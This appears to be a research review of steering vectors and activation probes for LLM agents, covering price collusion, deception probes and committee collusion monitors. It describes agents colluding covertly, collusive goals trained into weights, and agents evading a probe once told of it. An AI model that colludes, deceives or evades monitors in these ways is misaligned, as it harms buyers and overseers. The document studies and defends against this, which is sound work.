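The honesty vector did keep working after fine-tuning changed the model. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it behave badly on unrelated tasks and lowered its honesty score on MASK to 46.2%. The original model's vector raised the score to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP. Other bad behaviour was more persistent. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with StTP and 20.8% with StMP. A developer might therefore be able to keep using an honesty vector after some kinds of retraining, but could not expect it to correct all the bad behaviour the retraining caused.

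Changing the model does not test the effect of changing its opponents. In Among Us, the game gave the steered impostors an incentive to lie, but the crewmates benefited from hearing the truth. The only player with a reason to encourage an impostor's lies was the other impostor, which the researchers had also steered. The obvious next experiment is to steer only one impostor. Its unsteered partner could offer a false alibi for both of them at a meeting, and the steered impostor would have to contradict it or go along. In Secret Agenda, the other players' messages were scripted, so no player could respond to what the model said.

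Neither study let opponents adapt over repeated games. Crewmates that learned which players were honest could ask them directly what they had done, which would make the impostors lose even more often. In other settings, rivals might use the same knowledge to exploit an honest agent. Researchers have examined this risk in simulated markets.

Neither study placed a steered honest agent among unsteered liars, although an operator who controls only its own agent would often face this situation. Steering the crewmates but not the impostors would test it. A steered crewmate might tell an impostor whom it suspects or where it is going next, since the vector comes from examples in which leaving something out counts as dishonesty. Similarly, the invented sales agent might stop misreporting the cost of the part but also volunteer the lowest price its owner would accept. To detect this problem, researchers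 would have to measure what the steered agent reveals as well as whether its statements are true.

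## Steering pricing agents away from collusion

An operator can steer its own agent but usually not its rival's. This matters in a market because two sellers both gain from keeping prices high, and each gains even more by undercutting the other. Pricing agents can reach high prices without exchanging messages. Each sees the other's past prices, learns that its rival responds to a price cut with one of its own, and leaves its price unchanged. Economists call this tacit collusion. Buyers pay more even though nobody told either agent to collude. Researchers have trained probes to detect collusion, but in agents that were instructed to collude.

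In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper with experiments, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues tried to steer agents away from collusion. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Competitive and monopoly prices

In the simulated market, two firms sell similar but not identical products for 300 rounds. Each unit costs 1 dollar to make. In every round, each firm's agent reads the past prices and its own sales and profits, then sets a new price. Firm 1 then sells

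q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm.

At the Nash price, neither firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. Here that price is 1.473 dollars, and each firm earns 22.30 a round. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of both firms would choose to maximise their combined profit. It is 1.925, and each firm then earns 33.75. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) uses the same market and gives almost identical prices, 1.47 and 1.92. The measure of collusion places the average profit between these two benchmarks:

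profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Suppose both firms charge 1.70, about halfway between the two prices. Each sells 43.5 units and earns 0.70 × 43.5, or about 30.4. The profit gain is (30.4 − 22.3) ÷ (33.75 − 22.3), or about 0.71, so the firms get about 70% of the extra profit by raising prices about halfway.

Profit gain measures what sellers earn, so a lower profit gain does not always mean lower prices for buyers. When Riemer and colleagues told the agents to maximise profit but avoid collusion, the profit gain fell from 0.442 to 0.188, but the average price rose from 1.669 to 1.900. Two firms that steadily charged 1.900 would have had a profit gain close to 1, so the agents must have priced erratically, which hurt both buyers and sellers.

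### The collusion vector

To build the steering vector, Riemer and colleagues ran the game ten times with agents told only to maximise profit. From each round, they simulated the next ten rounds ten times and averaged the profit gain. They used these results to pick 50 rounds that favoured collusion and 50 that favoured competition, leaving out the first two rounds of each game. They averaged the activations over the agent's written reasoning in each set and subtracted the competitive average from the collusive one, so the vector points towards collusion.

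This method labels reasoning by its consequences, so nobody has to judge whether a passage sounds collusive. However, the vector may also capture other differences between the two sets, such as the size of the prices the agent is considering. How serious this is depends on how the researchers chose the rounds, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to the main text, they chose the rounds with the largest changes in expected profit gain, but according to the appendix, they chose those with the highest and lowest levels. Prices are probably already high in rounds with a high expected profit gain, so a vector built from levels would be more likely to represent high prices in general.

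The researchers scaled the vector to length 1 and added it at layer 18 of 28 as the agent wrote, with multipliers from −50 (towards competition) to +50 (towards collusion). Steering at layer 26 had almost no consistent effect on price, much as edits to late layers did little to restore Llama's answers under pressure from peers who gave wrong answers.

### Results with both agents steered

Steering at −50 lowered the average price from 1.669 to 1.494, removing 89% of the excess over the Nash price, and reduced the profit gain from 0.442 to 0.013. Steering at +50 raised the price to 1.766 and the profit gain to 0.781, the most profitable collusion in any of the experiments. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

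The prices may also have looked competitive because every run began with a round of prices within 5 cents of the Nash price, so agents that kept charging what they had charged before would stay close to it. Starting some runs near 1.925 would show whether steered agents bring a high price down. Averaging over all 300 rounds also includes the early ones, before collusion has had time to develop. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in a similar market that relied mainly on the last 50 rounds, when prices are closer to what buyers would face after the market settled.

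The same reasoning passages also produced working vectors for other models. At −50, five Qwen3 models had average prices between 1.480 and 1.575. Qwen3-14B's average price was 1.569, about a fifth of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, even though its profit gain was almost exactly zero. Measuring only profit would therefore make the fix look complete.

With a stronger model, a prompt may be enough to prevent collusion. GPT-5.4 charged 1.554 on average when told to maximise profit and 1.474, practically the Nash price, when also told to avoid collusion. Prompts can also push prices too low. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents, which value future profits, charged an average of 1.044 after being told to avoid collusion, 29% below a Nash price of 1.473. The case for steering pricing agents is therefore strongest for small models that handle such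 instructions badly.

The agents' written reasoning was a poor guide to their prices. Riemer and colleagues had seven language models rate how collusive the reasoning was, and the combined scores had no significant correlation with the multiplier. However, one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the most competitive agents 7.60 out of 10 for collusion and the most collusive agents 3.22. So large a difference suggests that steering changed the reasoning too, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that it changes behaviour without changing what the reasoning means. An operator who relied on this judge would have flagged the wrong agents.

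### One steered agent and higher costs

Riemer and colleagues also steered only one of the two agents, and repeated both versions in markets with higher costs. For these tests they report Pearson correlations between the multiplier and the outcome, with p-values, but not the prices themselves.

| Unit cost | Agents steered | Correlation with average price | Correlation with profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
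| 1.00 | One of two | 0.870 (p = 0.011) | 0.925 (p = 0.003) |
| 1.00 | Both | 0.951 (p = 0.001) | 0.974 (p < 0.001) |
| 3.20 | One of two | 0.839 (p = 0.018) | 0.967 (p < 0.001) |
| 3.20 | Both | 0.888 (p = 0.008) | 0.971 (p < 0.001) |
| 10.00 | One of two | 0.282 (p = 0.540) | 0.784 (p = 0.037) |
| 10.00 | Both | 0.461 (p = 0.298) | 0.864 (p = 0.012) |

In the two lower-cost settings, price and profit gain both follow the multiplier closely, even when only one agent is steered. In the highest-cost setting, the multiplier's link to average price is weak and not significant, whether the researchers steered one agent or both. They describe the steering as robust to changes in price scale. The results support that claim for profits, but they provide no good evidence that steering protects buyers from high prices in the highest-cost setting.

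It doesn't show that the fix fails there either, because the p-values match a calculation on only seven points, presumably one for each multiplier. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. For the higher-cost markets, the paper also gives benchmark Nash prices of 3.69 at a cost of 3.20 and 10.49 at a cost of 10, but its own demand formula implies about 4.71 and 14.73. Different benchmarks would not change the correlations, since profit gain is a linear function of profit, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about which market the agents faced.

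Even the strong correlations are little help in judging how well the fix works. A correlation measures how consistently the price follows the multiplier, not how much the price changes. The multiplier also ranges from −50 to +50, so much of the correlation could come from making agents more collusive. To know how one firm's fix affects buyers, an operator or regulator would need the average price with one agent at −50 and the other unsteered, which Riemer and colleagues do not give.

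With three firms and one steered agent, the correlations were not significant (0.543 for price and 0.488 for profit gain). With two steered agents, they rose to 0.847 and 0.822 and were significant. A single steered agent may therefore have too little influence when the other two can keep matching each other's prices.

Steering one agent also makes it different from the other, which could account for some of the effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that two similar, patient agents sustain high prices and that differences between agents weaken collusion, although a difference in model size alone does not. Steering one agent along a random direction instead would show how much of the effect depends on the collusion vector. The experiments above paired the steered agent with an unsteered copy of itself. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that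 prices depend on how each firm deploys its agent and on the competitors it faces, so the results may not hold against a rival firm's own system.

### Attitudes, moves and expectations

A steered agent might also learn to talk about competition without lowering its price. Riemer and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring prices, but many tests of steering rate only what a model writes. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared what Qwen 2.5-7B wrote with what it did. They instructed the model to be either selfless or self-interested and built an altruism vector from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas. They then added the vector at layer 20 while the model played simple games about money, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate how altruistic its answers were.

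Steering with the vector changed the model's moves. In the dictator game, the model receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to another player. It gave 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 with it. But the altruism ratings could rise much more than the payments. In a game about compensating a player for an earlier loss, the strongest steering tripled the rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

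In several games, steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. After a partner had kept all of an earlier investment, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent about 30 dollars. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the partner and point to the possible gains from investing again. A developer who tested the vector only by reading the model's explanations would have concluded that it worked.

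Steering away from a trait was less reliable than steering towards it. Strong steering against altruism made the model offer more money in two of the games. The collusion vector doesn't seem to have this problem, since steering against collusion moved the price further (down by 0.175) than steering towards it (up by 0.097). One reason may be that Riemer and colleagues contrasted two kinds of pricing that the agents had produced, so the negative direction also corresponded to real behaviour.

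Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of others, and rewrote the games so that it had to predict the other player's move. The expectation vectors shifted its predictions more than the vectors for its own altruism or forgiveness did. The model therefore seems to represent its own conduct at least partly separately from its opponent's, so a fix could change one without the other.

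This matters for pricing because tacit collusion depends on what each agent expects its rival to do. Suppose steering makes an agent willing to undercut its rival, but the agent still expects the rival to charge 1.925. The most profitable price for that round is about 1.66, well above the Nash price of 1.473. Steering the expectation as well might lower the agent's price. This is only a possibility, because Sun and Zhang tested one small model in single decisions, without a live opponent.

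### Who gains when only one firm has the fix

With just two prices to choose from, the pricing game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Here "cooperating" means charging the monopoly price. The demand formula gives these results for one round:

| Operator's price | Rival's price | Operator's profit | Rival's profit | Average price buyers pay |
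|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.30 | 22.30 | 1.473 |
| 1.473 | 1.925 | 36.80 | 11.80 | 1.537 |
| 1.925 | 1.473 | 11.80 | 36.80 | 1.537 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.75 | 33.75 | 1.925 |

The third row shows what happens when an operator steers its agent to cooperate and the rival's agent is unsteered. The rival takes most of the customers, and the operator earns about half of what it would earn by competing. Buyers are fairly well protected, but only because the rival is exploiting the steered agent. If the rival also steers its agent to cooperate, buyers lose that protection and pay 1.925. A vector that makes agents more cooperative could therefore raise prices in a market, even though it may look like a safety measure in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where nobody outside the game is affected.

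The second row shows the outcome when one agent is steered to compete. Most customers move to the cheaper firm, so a single steered agent brings the average price paid down to 1.537 even if the rival keeps its price at 1.925. The steered agent's operator also earns more, at least until the rival responds. The rival can nearly double its profit by cutting its price to 1.473, and both firms then earn 22.30. Buyers are then fully protected from collusive pricing, but the operator earns a third less than it would have by colluding.

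Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, measured exploitation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They steered Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, towards agreeableness. Against an opponent that always defected, the model's median cooperation rate rose from zero to 0.44. Each time it cooperated, it received five years in prison instead of three, which added roughly nine years over the whole game. Two agreeable agents together served 60% fewer years than two unsteered agents. But across the pairings, agents steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness consistently received the longest individual sentences.

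A smaller pilot, Chojnacki's *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), had no live opponent. It gave Gemma-2B all 64 possible histories of three rounds and measured how likely the model was to defect in the fourth. Without steering, the average probability of defection was about 55%. Steering towards an autoencoder feature for sacrifice lowered it to 22%, and steering away from that feature raised it to 69%. This suggests that steering can change a move, but the pilot didn't test whether the change would last against an opponent who exploits it.

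A competitive agent may also make its rival more competitive. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models play a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When asked for a move without any reasoning, the three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves, but their cooperation collapsed when the partner was Llama-3-8B, which almost always defected. If pricing agents respond the same way, one competitive agent could lower both agents' prices. However, the larger models' unconditional cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", so the result may have little bearing on agents that choose prices.

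### Incentives to keep the fix

If an operator and its rival both charge 1.925 and the operator starts steering its agent to compete, the operator earns 3.05 more in the first round, but 11.45 less in every round after the rival cuts its price. Buyers benefit from the lower prices. Riemer and colleagues point out that tacit collusion is largely legal, and that a firm which avoids profitable agents may fall behind competitors that use them. An operator that expects its rival to collude therefore has little reason to keep the fix.

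If the rival's agent is firmly steered to compete, however, an operator that removed its own fix and charged 1.925 would earn 11.80 instead of 22.30, and the rival wouldn't raise its price in response. Dropping competitive steering is profitable only if both firms do so. With cooperative steering, each operator gains in the short run by removing the fix, whatever its rival does.

This favours a requirement that applies to every firm in a market. Riemer and colleagues propose certifying agents by their behaviour against a varied set of opponents, including known collusive and competitive ones. An agent would have to price near the Nash level, since low profits could result from bad pricing. A firm would lose its certificate if it fine-tuned the agent, added instructions or changed the agent's activations. A regulator would need to be able to enforce the last condition, because a firm that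 controls the multiplier could reverse the fix by changing it from −50 to +50, which produced the strongest collusion in these experiments.

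## Whether collusion probes read the instruction or the decision

Researchers usually train collusion probes on two groups of agents, one told to collude and one not. Rose and colleagues did this in their benchmark, a set of simulated committee discussions. A probe trained on these groups can score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agents decide. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested for this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that were told to collude but refused. They conclude that collusion probes mostly detect the instruction.

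### Agents that refuse

The study reuses the benchmark's 50 committee scenarios. Three to eight agents, all played by Qwen3-14B, discuss a choice between two options for four rounds and then vote. The evidence supports one option, and the colluders push the other, which Mohsin and Rahman call the target. In one scenario, a committee must decide whether a state should fix security holes in its voting software before an election or accept the vendor's assurance that the software is safe. Two members receive a private instruction, which includes a motive, to steer the committee towards the vendor's option without being noticed. They agree in a private channel to present the holes as hard to exploit, then argue this in public as if each had reached that view alone.

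The refusers receive the same instruction and the same invitation to the private channel, plus a note saying that they have decided not to go along. They tell their partners so in 681 of 706 private replies. Other comparison groups resemble colluders in different ways. Some agents have a private channel and an honest reason to coordinate, and some openly state a preference for the target. There were 1,900 comparison episodes and 1,000 collusion attempts. An attempt succeeded if every colluder voted for the target, and 412 did. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five wordings and tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings that were not used to train it.

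What a high score can mean depends on how the compared groups differ.

| Groups compared | What differs | What a probe may have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and uninstructed agents | Instruction, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers, with the instruction and private messages deleted | What the agents wrote in public | Traces of collusion in the wording |
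| Agents free to choose: those that join and those that refuse | Decision, and what they wrote as a result | The decision, or its traces in the text |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights and agents with honest training | Weights, goal, decision | The goal, the decision or another trace of the training |
| Any episodes scored after the vote | Outcome | The outcome |

No row completely isolates the decision. Even the refusers got their decision from the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman therefore draw conclusions only where several comparisons agree.

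Work on single models had already given reason to suspect that probes read the instruction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but they still answered correctly in 29% to 41% of cases. A probe on the 4-billion-parameter model scored an AUROC of 0.998 on the lies and 0.999 on the correct answers given under the same instruction, so it had evidently learned to recognise the prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens.

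### Reading the votes

When a monitor scores an episode after the vote, the text it reads already contains the result. Successful collusion always includes votes for the target, and honest episodes rarely do. Mohsin and Rahman wrote a rule that flags an episode if anyone voted for the target. The rule reached an AUROC of 0.990 without access to the model's activations, but it detects nothing before the vote.

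The same problem inflated the scores of language models that judged the conversations. Two judges each had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. In a second task, where a board reviews a change to a program, honest boards sometimes approve the flawed change too. The voting rule still ranked episodes well, with an AUROC of 0.98, but caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false alarm rate. The results below come from before the vote unless stated otherwise, and they count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

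### Colluders and refusers

Mohsin and Rahman first trained a probe in the usual way, on colluders and honest agents. The probe could not separate colluders from agents that refused to collude (AUROC 0.46), and it did little better at separating them from agents that coordinated honestly (0.60). At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 6% of collusion attempts.

They then trained an improved probe whose negative examples included the refusers and the other comparison groups. It averages the scores from layers 16, 18 and 20 at the last token of each public message, and the group's risk score is the highest score of any agent. It caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00).

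However, the refusers' prompts contain a note that the colluders' prompts lack, so the probe could get this result from the prompt alone. To check, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. They repeated the test in three other settings:

| Setting | AUROC with the instruction | AUROC without it |
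|---|---|---|
| Committee, Qwen3-14B (main experiment) | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Code review, Qwen3-14B | 1.000 | 0.746 |
| Committee, Mistral-Small-24B | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Committee, Qwen3-32B | 0.999 | 0.774 |

Before running these replications, the researchers decided that an AUROC of 0.75 or less without the instruction would confirm the finding. The code review replication just met this threshold and the replications on two other models just missed it, although the margins of uncertainty for all three include 0.75. The drop in AUROC is large in every experiment, but largest in the main one.

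Deleting the instruction also removes the agent's private agreement from the context. The model then recomputes its activations without either, so the only trace of the agent's decision is in its public messages. An agent that had decided to collude but wrote a neutral message would look honest in this test. The drop to 0.61 therefore shows that the probe relied on hidden text in the context, but not how much it relied on the instruction and how much on the agent's own agreement.

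Comparing the colluders' episodes with one another avoids this problem. In some, the colluders had the same instruction as in the others but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The improved probe flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted and 5% of those with refusers. A probe that read only the instruction would have flagged colluders equally often whether or not they acted, and one that read only the decision would have flagged few of the inactive colluders. The result is between the two, but closer to what an instruction-only probe would give.

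The probe does recognise the instruction well. A classifier that counted words in the agents' prompts and private messages caught only 49% of attempts, because it handled new wordings less well than the probe. The probe also used information that the public conversation often lacks. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best monitor of public positions they could. It was given the option each agent had argued for in every round, but it caught only 5% of all attempts and none of these silent ones. The probe caught 77% of the silent ones. Its large lead over text monitors therefore comes mostly from the information it has access to, and a better text monitor limited to public positions could not close the gap.

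### AcMAS and deviations from normal activations

A monitor can also do without examples of collusion and look for agents whose activations are unusual. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, proposed a detector of this kind called AcMAS. It averages the activations of normal agents, each scaled to length 1, and measures how far a new activation points away from that average:

μ = mean(h ÷ |h|) over normal runs

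divergence = 1 − (h ÷ |h|)·μ

Here h is the activation at the final layer and the last token that the agent wrote. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set at 0.12, AcMAS flags the agent and steers it back towards the average:

h′ = h + λ(μ − h)

The strength λ grows from 0 at the threshold to 1 at a divergence of 0.35.

Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS against hidden instructions in messages, manipulated tool output and false information planted in an agent's memory. Its F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are real, ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. Steering reduced the attacks' success rate from 85–91% to 2–5%. But only the compromised agents had hostile material in their inputs, so AcMAS may have detected that material rather than its effect on the agent.

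Mohsin and Rahman re-implemented the detector, because its code is not public, and predicted that it would react to the instruction. Its AUROC was 0.930 for separating colluders from uninstructed agents, but only 0.568 for separating colluders from refusers. At its own threshold, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of uninstructed agents. An operator who also used AcMAS's steering would therefore edit refusers almost as often as colluders.

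More normal examples are unlikely to solve this. They help when the topic changes. Xu and colleagues report that AcMAS gets worse in a new domain but recovers after 50 to 100 normal runs from that domain. But when Mohsin and Rahman built the average from all their benign messages, the AUROC against refusers was still only 0.572.

Probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, have a similar weakness. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that seven numbers describing the text's position and length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test without using the model. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, four simple features, such as message length and speaking position, likewise separated colluders from uninstructed agents with an AUROC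 of 0.883, but they separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.542.

For injections, better training examples largely solved the problem. Kale and Vishwanath added copies of the training conversations without the injection, and harmless text formatted like an attack. With the same classifier, false alarms fell from 59% to 17% on the clean conversations and from 95% to 11% on the harmless text, in applications that the probe had seen in training. This works for injections because the monitor is supposed to detect foreign instructions. Mohsin and Rahman's improved collusion probe was trained on equivalent examples but still relied heavily on the instruction. To do better, a probe has to be trained on agents that read the same prompt and made different choices.

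### Probes trained on free choices

Mohsin and Rahman created such agents by giving them the instruction, the invitation and a sentence saying that the decision was theirs. By a loose standard, 1,802 agents joined, either by agreeing in private or by voting for the target, and 560 refused. A strict standard, which required both, left 674 joiners. A probe trained to separate the strict joiners from the refusers cannot use the instruction, because both groups received it.

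| Test | Improved probe | Free-choice probe |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners and refusers with the same prompt (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and scripted refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages deleted (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Colluders and honest coordinators, with the same deletion (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Share of attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

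The free-choice probe separated colluders from scripted refusers well, even though its training data contained no refusal notes. It also kept more of its signal after the deletion. Mohsin and Rahman take this as evidence that the activations contain the decision itself.

The evidence for that is modest. After the deletion, any difference between the groups has to come from what the agents wrote in public, so 0.73 measures how far the decision shows in an agent's wording. When the researchers used looser labels based only on votes, the figure dropped to 0.62, about the same as for the improved probe. In the full context, the probe can also pick up the agent's own private message agreeing to take part. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, who also agree with partners in private, and Mohsin and Rahman say the probe encodes private agreement more than covert intent.

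The probe's first version caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding comparison groups without a collusion instruction raised this to 30%, and adding agents that were free to choose whether to coordinate honestly raised it to 45%. Adding more examples of agents that joined the collusion did not help. One version caught 32% of attempts with 214 of these examples and 30% with all 1,802. More informative negative examples, or a model in which the decision has a stronger signal, would therefore probably help more.

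Studies of single models support training probes on free choices. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was told to tell with lies it chose to tell when the scenario gave it an incentive. Probes trained on the chosen lies reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones, while probes trained on the instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on the chosen ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a larger gap, with a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely separated spontaneous lies from them.

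### A goal trained into the weights

Mohsin and Rahman also removed the instruction altogether. They trained a small set of additional weights for Qwen3-14B on replies from colluders that had acted, leaving the instruction out of the training text, and trained a comparison set on replies from honest coordinators. They then ran committees on ten new scenarios in which every agent had an honest prompt. In a pilot, agents with the collusive weights voted for the target 96.1% of the time, while agents with the honest weights or no additional weights never did.

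The improved probe distinguished agents with collusive weights from agents with honest weights with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe reached 0.928. Both had been trained only on agents with instructions in their prompts. A classifier that counted words in the public messages reached 0.807, even though it had been trained on these same episodes. On 133 messages that agents wrote before any colluder had argued for the target, in public or in private, the improved probe reached 0.970, but the free-choice probe fell to 0.668, with an uncertainty range that includes chance.

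So the improved probe does more than recognise an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it detects an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. This would explain why it flagged many colluders that never acted and recognised the instruction in new wordings. But the colluders' replies may have left another trace in the weights, such as a style of argument, and the comparison with honest weights does not rule this out.

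Related evidence comes from models that other researchers built. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell models' denials from their honest answers to control questions, using seven sets of models trained to have hidden goals or behaviours. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for an earlier probe that is run after asking the model whether it lied. Goals in the weights thus seem detectable in more than one kind of model, though these tests involved single models, not groups.

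However, the original thresholds were no longer suitable. At the threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the original committees, the improved probe flagged every committee with the collusive weights, but also 21% of those with the honest weights and 28% of those with the unmodified model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive committees. An operator worried about a tampered model would first have to reset the threshold using runs from a version known to be sound.

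### Erasing the direction

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether the probe's direction contributes to collusion by erasing it from the colluders' activations while they wrote. Collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts (uncertainty range 18% to 35%), down from 41%. When they erased a random direction instead, the rate was 43%, so general damage from editing is unlikely to explain the drop.

The researchers also added the direction to refusers' activations. The refusers did not start to collude, even at strengths that garbled their text.

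The first result is evidence that the direction plays a causal part, since removing it made colluders less successful. The second shows that its presence is not enough to produce collusion. Both results make sense if the direction represents holding an active goal, because a colluder needs the goal to collude, but an agent can be given the goal and still decline. Refusers are a hard case, though, because the note that the model has decided not to take part stays in their prompt, and the added direction has to overcome it. A fairer test would add the direction to agents that are free to choose and measure whether more than the usual three quarters or so join.

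Erasing the direction is a weak fix. In the setting for which the researchers built the direction, erasing it prevents a little over a third of successful collusion and leaves a harm rate of 26%. The monitor still flagged every edited episode, including those in which the collusion had failed, so an operator could not use the alarm to judge whether the fix had worked.

Mohsin and Rahman erased the direction that detected collusion best, but that may not be the direction that controls it most, so a different one might work better. In Luikham's experiments, the best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect chosen deception (53% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%). Llama invented some answers without any instruction to lie. Steering away from the direction for instructed lies made 97% of those answers honest, compared with 86% for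 the direction from chosen lies and 35% for random directions. The sample was small, but the result suggests that examples of instructed misconduct can be a good basis for a fix even when they are a poor basis for a monitor.

### New tasks and uninstructed collusion

The improved probe ranked episodes well when Mohsin and Rahman moved it to a new task. It had an AUROC of 0.994 when trained on committees and tested on code review, and 0.966 in the other direction. But a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the training task gave 2.5% on code review and 4.0% on committees. Honest episodes from the new task are enough to correct the threshold.

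New wordings of the instructions also shifted the scores. Setting the threshold on a wording left out of training brought the false-alarm rate back to 1.0%. But both tasks have the same structure, and in both the colluders receive a private instruction, so a probe that recognises such instructions should transfer well between them. In the committees, a live version of the alarm usually went off in the same round the instruction arrived.

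The improved probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) when Mohsin and Rahman applied it to published episodes in which agents had begun to collude without being instructed to. A classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because these agents discussed their collusion openly. Rose and colleagues' probes transferred partially to uninstructed collusion, so complete failure may not be typical. The episodes also differed from the training data in their setting and in how openly the agents colluded, so the missing instruction may not be the only cause of the failure. Still, operators have little evidence that this probe would detect collusion that agents begin on their own.

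### False alarms in deployment

Real collusion is probably rare, so most alarms could be false even at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose agents complete 100,000 episodes and collude, or try to, in 100 of them. A probe with 86% recall at that rate would catch 86 of the 100 and raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. The table shows this calculation for both probes and for a stricter threshold that Mohsin and Rahman also tested.

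| Probe | False-alarm rate | Attempts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved probe | 1% | 86 | 999 | 8% |
| Free-choice probe | 1% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| Improved probe | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Free-choice probe | 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

The stricter threshold looks much better, but the estimate is based on about four false alarms among 3,894 comparison episodes. If the false-alarm rate rose to 4%, as it did between the two tasks, about 2% of the improved probe's alarms would be real at the same recall.

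A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a low false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

The improved probe could still be useful as a first filter. It would reduce 100,000 episodes to 1,085, each about 80 times as likely to contain an attempt as one picked at random. Someone would then have to examine each of those episodes. In more than half of the attempts in this study, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the reviewer would need the agents' prompts and private messages. An operator who has those can look for the instruction directly. The probe is therefore most useful when the operator cannot see where the goal came from, for example after an attacker has taken over an agent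 or tampered with its weights. Even then, the reviewer would have to find out whether the agent had acted on the goal.

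## Agents told that their internals are monitored

The committee agents described so far had no reason to think that anyone was reading their activations. In deployment, agents might learn that they are monitored from a system prompt, a published paper or another agent. The pressure on the monitor has three possible levels: the agent only knows about the monitor, someone has told the agent to evade it, or training has shaped the agent to keep the monitor's score low. Researchers have measured the first two in committees, and knowledge alone more than doubled the share of attempts that a fixed alarm missed.

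### A fixed alarm and informed agents

Mohsin and Rahman told every agent in their committee task, honest or not, that a monitor was reading its messages and internal state. In a further test, they also told the colluders to try to evade it. Mohsin and Rahman left the probe and its threshold unchanged.

| What the agents were told | Attempts caught | Attempts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a monitor | 87% | 13% |
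| A monitor is reading messages and internals | 71% | 29% |
| The same, and colluders should evade it | 55% | 45% |

False alarms fell almost to zero at the same time, so an operator who judged the monitor by its false alarms would think it had improved while it was missing more collusion.

Telling agents about a monitor might still be worthwhile if it deterred them from colluding. To keep the number of undetected attempts the same, the warning would have to prevent about 55% of attempts, or 71% if the remaining colluders also tried to evade the monitor. The experiment can't show whether a warning would deter that many, because the colluders were told to collude and every such episode counted as an attempt.

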